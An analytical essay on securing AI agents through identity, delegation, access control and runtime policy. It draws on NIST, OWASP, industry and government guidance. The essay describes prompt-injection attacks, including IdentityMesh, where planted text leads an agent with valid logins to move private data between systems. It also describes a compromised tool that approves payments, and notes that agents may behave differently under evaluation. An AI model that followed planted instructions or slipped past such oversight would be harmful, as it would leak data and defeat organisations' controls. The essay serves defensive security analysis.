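
MCP Inspector, which developers use to test their servers, had an older kind of flaw. It accepted unverified input, so an attacker could send it a crafted message that ran commands on the developer's computer. A gateway between an agent and its servers would not have helped, because the attack went directly to Inspector. Developers had to install version 0.14.1 to fix the flaw.

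## Agent identity and governance as the next security problem

Someone has to write a gateway's rules and connect agents to it. The second half of Schulman's May 2025 article is about who does that work. He argues that human supervision cannot keep pace with the number of agents, and that some agents never go through a security review. Companies' identity and access management (IAM) systems, which establish who is requesting access and what they may do, were designed for human users. Compliance frameworks offer little guidance on how to audit a chain of decisions or decide who is responsible for the result.

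Hence his advice to treat agents like any other powerful actor, which means checking them, watching them and holding them to enforceable rules.

### Two thousand agents for each employee

For the claim about supervision, Schulman borrows a figure from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who he says envisions companies of 50,000 employees "overseeing 100 million or more AI agents". That is 2,000 agents per employee. If every agent needs one approval in an eight-hour day, the time available for each approval is

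$$\frac{8 \times 3600\ \text{seconds}}{2000} = 14.4\ \text{seconds}$$

with no breaks and no other work.

Huang's figure is aspirational. IBTimes UK's *US Tech Company, Not Google Or Salesforce, Wants To Employ 50,000 Employees* quotes him as "hoping" that Nvidia will someday have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants. He was talking about one company, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention employees overseeing anything. Angelo (2026), in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*, reports that Huang now has a much more modest hope of 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents in ten years. Each employee would then have 100 agents and nearly five minutes per approval. McKinsey already has about 25,000 agents for 40,000 employees, according to its chief executive, so the same rule would give its staff less than one approval a day each.

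The number of actions matters more than the number of agents. Lasso told SiliconANGLE that it covers tens of thousands of agents and billions of requests and actions a month. Even two billion spread over 100,000 agents would be 20,000 a month each, or more than 650 a day. Some of that traffic presumably comes from ordinary chatbots, so this is a rough estimate. But an employee who had to approve every action of one such agent would have to make one decision roughly every 43 seconds of the working day, so Schulman's point holds even without Huang's ratio.

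This argument holds only against approving every action, though. If one agent in a hundred needs an approval on a given day, even 2,000 agents per employee leaves the employee 24 minutes for each approval. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand take this selective approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, they want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records.

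Schulman adds that attackers may flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading them. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an older trick in which a thief sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". Users can also stop reading requests without an attacker involved, because they get used to clicking "allow" when an agent asks too often.

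Even an alert reviewer can make a bad decision, and OWASP lists cases in which an agent's polished explanation misleads people into approving something harmful. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) therefore recommends asking for consent on a separate screen, with a risk summary that the agent didn't write. Auth0 has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells the login software that would display the screen.

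### Shadow agents

Schulman uses "shadow agents" for agents that a company uses without a formal security review. Developers launch some of them quietly, and others arrive inside online software the company already uses. A supplier can add an agent to its product without anyone at the company installing anything, and the agent can reach whatever data the product holds.

If a salesperson connects an agent to the customer database with their own password, the database records a login by an authorized employee, so the security team can't tell from the log that an agent is involved. NIST says that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common, and that agents running on employees' own machines make it hard to keep a central register of agents.

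The Coalition for Secure AI, which Lasso joined in 2024, recommends that companies start by finding and registering every agent. Its paper *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* (2026) also calls for abolishing shared accounts and keeping logs that nobody can alter. In April 2026, Schulman gave similar advice, to find the agents first. Neither he nor the coalition estimates how many agents are unregistered. Angelo cites a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure doesn't separate reviewed agents from unreviewed ones.

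### What an identity check establishes

"Identity" covers several checks. Suppose Maya, a sales manager, asks the sales assistant to correct a customer's address. Authentication establishes that the program contacting the database is the sales assistant. Authorization determines whether the assistant may change addresses. Delegation determines whether it is acting for Maya, and with how much of her authority. She may be allowed to delete customer records, but she hasn't asked the assistant to do that. Attribution lets someone who later reads the log see that the assistant made the change at Maya's request.

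Delegation is especially difficult with agents. Maya's request may pass from the assistant to a second agent, then to an MCP server and finally to the database. The Coalition for Secure AI says the most common mistake it sees is passing Maya's access token down this chain, which lets any program along the way pose as her. It recommends exchanging the token at each boundary for a new one that names both Maya and the program acting for her. The permissions can shrink at each exchange but never grow. Tobin South and colleagues propose a similar framework for "authenticated, authorized, and auditable delegation" in a paper presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Their framework lets people restrict what an agent does for them and trace who is accountable.

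The coalition's report from the RSAC 2026 security conference supports Schulman's emphasis on identity. The speakers presented nearly 40 threats to MCP systems, and the audience kept asking about identity and authorization. One audience's questions are weak evidence, but the report also describes a real failure at the work-management company Asana. In May 2025, the month of Schulman's article, a flaw there let data cross between customer organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them. The coalition attributes this to a failure to properly check whose authority a server was acting on.

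### Is IAM really unfit for agents?

Schulman writes that IAM systems are designed for people, "not autonomous agents". He then writes that these systems "can't fail" to validate non-human identities effectively, but he evidently meant the opposite.

The intended claim is too broad, because IAM systems have long managed accounts for software such as backup scripts. NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades, including shared passwords, keys that never expire and excessive access. It recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The Coalition for Secure AI agrees with Schulman that traditional IAM assumes a human user who logs in once and stays trusted for the session, but it tells companies to extend the systems they have rather than start from scratch.

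An administrator can list a backup script's permissions in advance, but doing the same for an agent is much harder. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

Giving an agent its user's permissions is riskier than it looks, according to *AI Agent Security* by Oso, a company that sells authorization software. Companies routinely give employees too much access and rely on them to know which records to leave alone. An employee can also click through only so many screens in a day. An agent with the same access may lack that judgement and works far faster. Oso recommends limiting the agent to permissions that it, its user and the task all have in common.

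### An agent with valid credentials can still be misled

Eleven weeks after Schulman's article, Lasso's own researchers raised a more serious objection. In *IdentityMesh*, Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) studied agents that hold one person's logins to several systems. An outsider can plant text in a system the agent reads and so cause the agent to move private information from one system to another, even though the user has made only a routine request. Every login is valid, and each system permits the access requested of it.

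The researchers describe this in an assistant connected through MCP, a custom-built support agent and an AI browser. It combines prompt injection with broad permissions, both already well known, though they present it as a newly discovered vulnerability. Their useful addition is to show that systems with separate logins are no longer isolated from each other once one agent can use them all. They don't say how often the attack succeeded.

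Schulman warns that without continuous identity verification, "spoofed or malicious agents" can go undetected. The agent in this research is neither, so it would pass every identity check. Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent a single, narrow identity, but concede that this wouldn't always help, citing their own first scenario. They also want a person to approve every transfer of information between systems. For the sales assistant, which connects the mail system with the customer database, that means approving almost everything it does, and Schulman had just explained why that doesn't scale.

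OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, also puts other risks ahead of identity:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

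TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a goal hijack as malicious content changing what an agent is trying to achieve. An attacker can hijack an agent's goal, or get it to misuse a tool, even when its credentials are valid. Still, identity ranks third among the list's ten risks, and excessive privilege is one cause of tool misuse.

Auth0 has a strong incentive to oversell identity controls, but it admits that they cannot prevent a compromised component, a flaw that lets an attacker run code, or a cascade of errors. It argues that they limit how far the damage spreads, which is a more defensible claim than Schulman's complaint about IAM.

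### The agent as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive has since supported Schulman's comparison with other powerful actors. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat AI models as they treat insiders who could harm them. Models can cause harm without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Like Schulman, he recommends identity checks, limited privileges and logs, and stresses that companies have decades of practice with all of them.

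Nadella is more specific, saying that the controls must sit outside the model so that it can't bypass them, and that an authorized person must always be able to stop it mid-task. He says no model should verify its own work, and warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". Microsoft sells both AI agents and identity software, so, like Schulman, he is not a neutral source.

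The comparison with insiders has limits. Employers rely partly on employees' fear of losing their jobs and their ability to notice strange requests. A company can't count on either with an agent, so it has to rely more on restricting access and monitoring actions.

### Schulman's four measures

Only one of Schulman's four measures is mainly about identity. To control non-human identities, he wants companies to validate each agent, learn its normal behaviour and flag departures from it. This could catch a thief using the sales assistant's key from an unfamiliar machine. It might also catch the assistant suddenly reading the entire customer list, but it would probably miss a planted instruction that kept the assistant within its usual routine. NIST recommends a simpler precaution against theft, which is to use short-lived tokens that work only for the program that received them.

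He also wants to secure retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a company's documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. If an employee asks about bonuses and the agent can search every personnel file, the answer could include a colleague's salary. Strict access control would prevent this by limiting the search to documents that the employee may see.

The search typically compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Schulman recommends monitoring the embeddings for adversarial patterns, which might expose a planted document written to match many questions. He also wants companies to check whether the similarity scores leak data. Neither measure reliably stops an instruction hidden in an ordinary-looking document that the employee is allowed to read.

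Schulman wants automated red teaming to run before, during and after deployment. It could reveal, for example, that a model update has made the agent obey planted text it used to ignore. Lasso cites a test at an unnamed global healthcare provider. SiliconANGLE reports that Lasso's team pulled every patient record and "was able to alter prescriptions". In Mitchell's version, the team did alter prescriptions delivered to patients, which would be alarming in a test. Red teaming finds only what its attacks trigger, and the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

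Finally, Schulman wants companies to set policies for their agents, enforce them at runtime and log what happens. A policy might let the sales assistant email customers only about their own records. If a gateway or the mail system enforced that policy, it would stop the assistant from sending out the full customer list, whether an attacker or a mistake caused the attempt. Writing the policy into the model's instructions isn't enough because, as Oso puts it, prompts are "interpreted, not enforced". Logs help show afterwards who or what was responsible, and companies can review permissions to remove access that an agent no longer needs.

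Of Schulman's four remedies, runtime policies are the best against the IdentityMesh attack, since they can block a harmful transfer even when every login is valid. Schulman acknowledges that agents can "get pushed into doing something harmful", so his remedies cover more than his complaint about IAM suggests. But the policies are difficult to write in advance, because companies value agents for handling tasks nobody spelled out.

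### Guidance issued since the article

Official guidance on agents has grown considerably since Schulman complained about the lack of it. In a February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues propose linking an agent's actions to its own identity and to the person who delegated the authority, and tracking which prompts and data sources contributed to an action. This comes close to the audit of decision chains that Schulman found missing.

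The draft is still only a proposal. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The draft also excludes external agents from untrusted sources and RAG, which is the subject of one of Schulman's four measures.

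The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is more complete and more cautious than Schulman's. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

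The agencies agree with Schulman that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. But they want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, which counts against his call for "a fundamentally different operational model". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimal permissions, continuous monitoring, comprehensive logging and regular red teaming, much as Schulman had. It also kept human approval for high-impact actions. This is all advice, so the gap he described is narrower for companies looking for guidance than for those waiting for binding rules.

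### From identity to intent

In 2026 Schulman began to put more weight on what an agent is trying to do. Lasso Security's *Intent Under Control* (2026), the announcement of his 11 May webinar, calls intent "the new attack surface" and describes a shift "from content risk to behavioral risk". These are the company's words and not necessarily his, but he made a similar point at the September launch of the LEAP guardrail, when he spoke about inspecting what agents do as well as what they say.

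LEAP runs on ordinary processors and judges most traffic immediately. It sends harder cases to a second system, RAPID, which uses a language model to check them against a policy written in plain language. Lasso says that running a large model on every request is so expensive that most companies inspect only part of their AI traffic. Ophir Dror told SiliconANGLE that having agents oversee other agents is a great idea "unless you are the one paying the bill".

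According to Lasso's own benchmarks, LEAP reaches a verdict in under five milliseconds and handles thousands of times the traffic of existing guardrails. Working sequentially at five milliseconds per decision, it could make 5.76 million decisions in an eight-hour day, compared with 2,000 for the employee in the calculation from Huang's figure. With LEAP, Lasso addresses the oversight problem by having software make nearly all the decisions.

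The launch figures cover speed and cost but not accuracy. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Mitchell reports what share of attacks LEAP catches or how often it flags legitimate work. At a billion actions a month, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms a month. Having people review them would bring back the fatigue Schulman warned about, while blocking the flagged actions automatically would stop a lot of legitimate work.

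The focus on intent mostly extends Schulman's 2025 argument, which already called for behavioural profiling and policies enforced at runtime. It also corrects the emphasis on identity, although he doesn't present it as a correction. The agent in the IdentityMesh research does the wrong thing despite having the right identity, and a check on intent is meant to catch such cases.

Intent is hard to check, however, because software has to infer it. Asking the model is not enough because, as Nadella points out, nobody yet knows how to make models' accounts of their reasoning consistently faithful. Comparing the agent's actions with its assigned task works better, but it depends on knowing who assigned the task. If Maya tells the sales assistant to send the customer list to a new distributor, the assistant will read the list and email it to an outside address, just as it would for a thief. The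 guardrail therefore has to verify that the request came from Maya and that she may share the list with that recipient.
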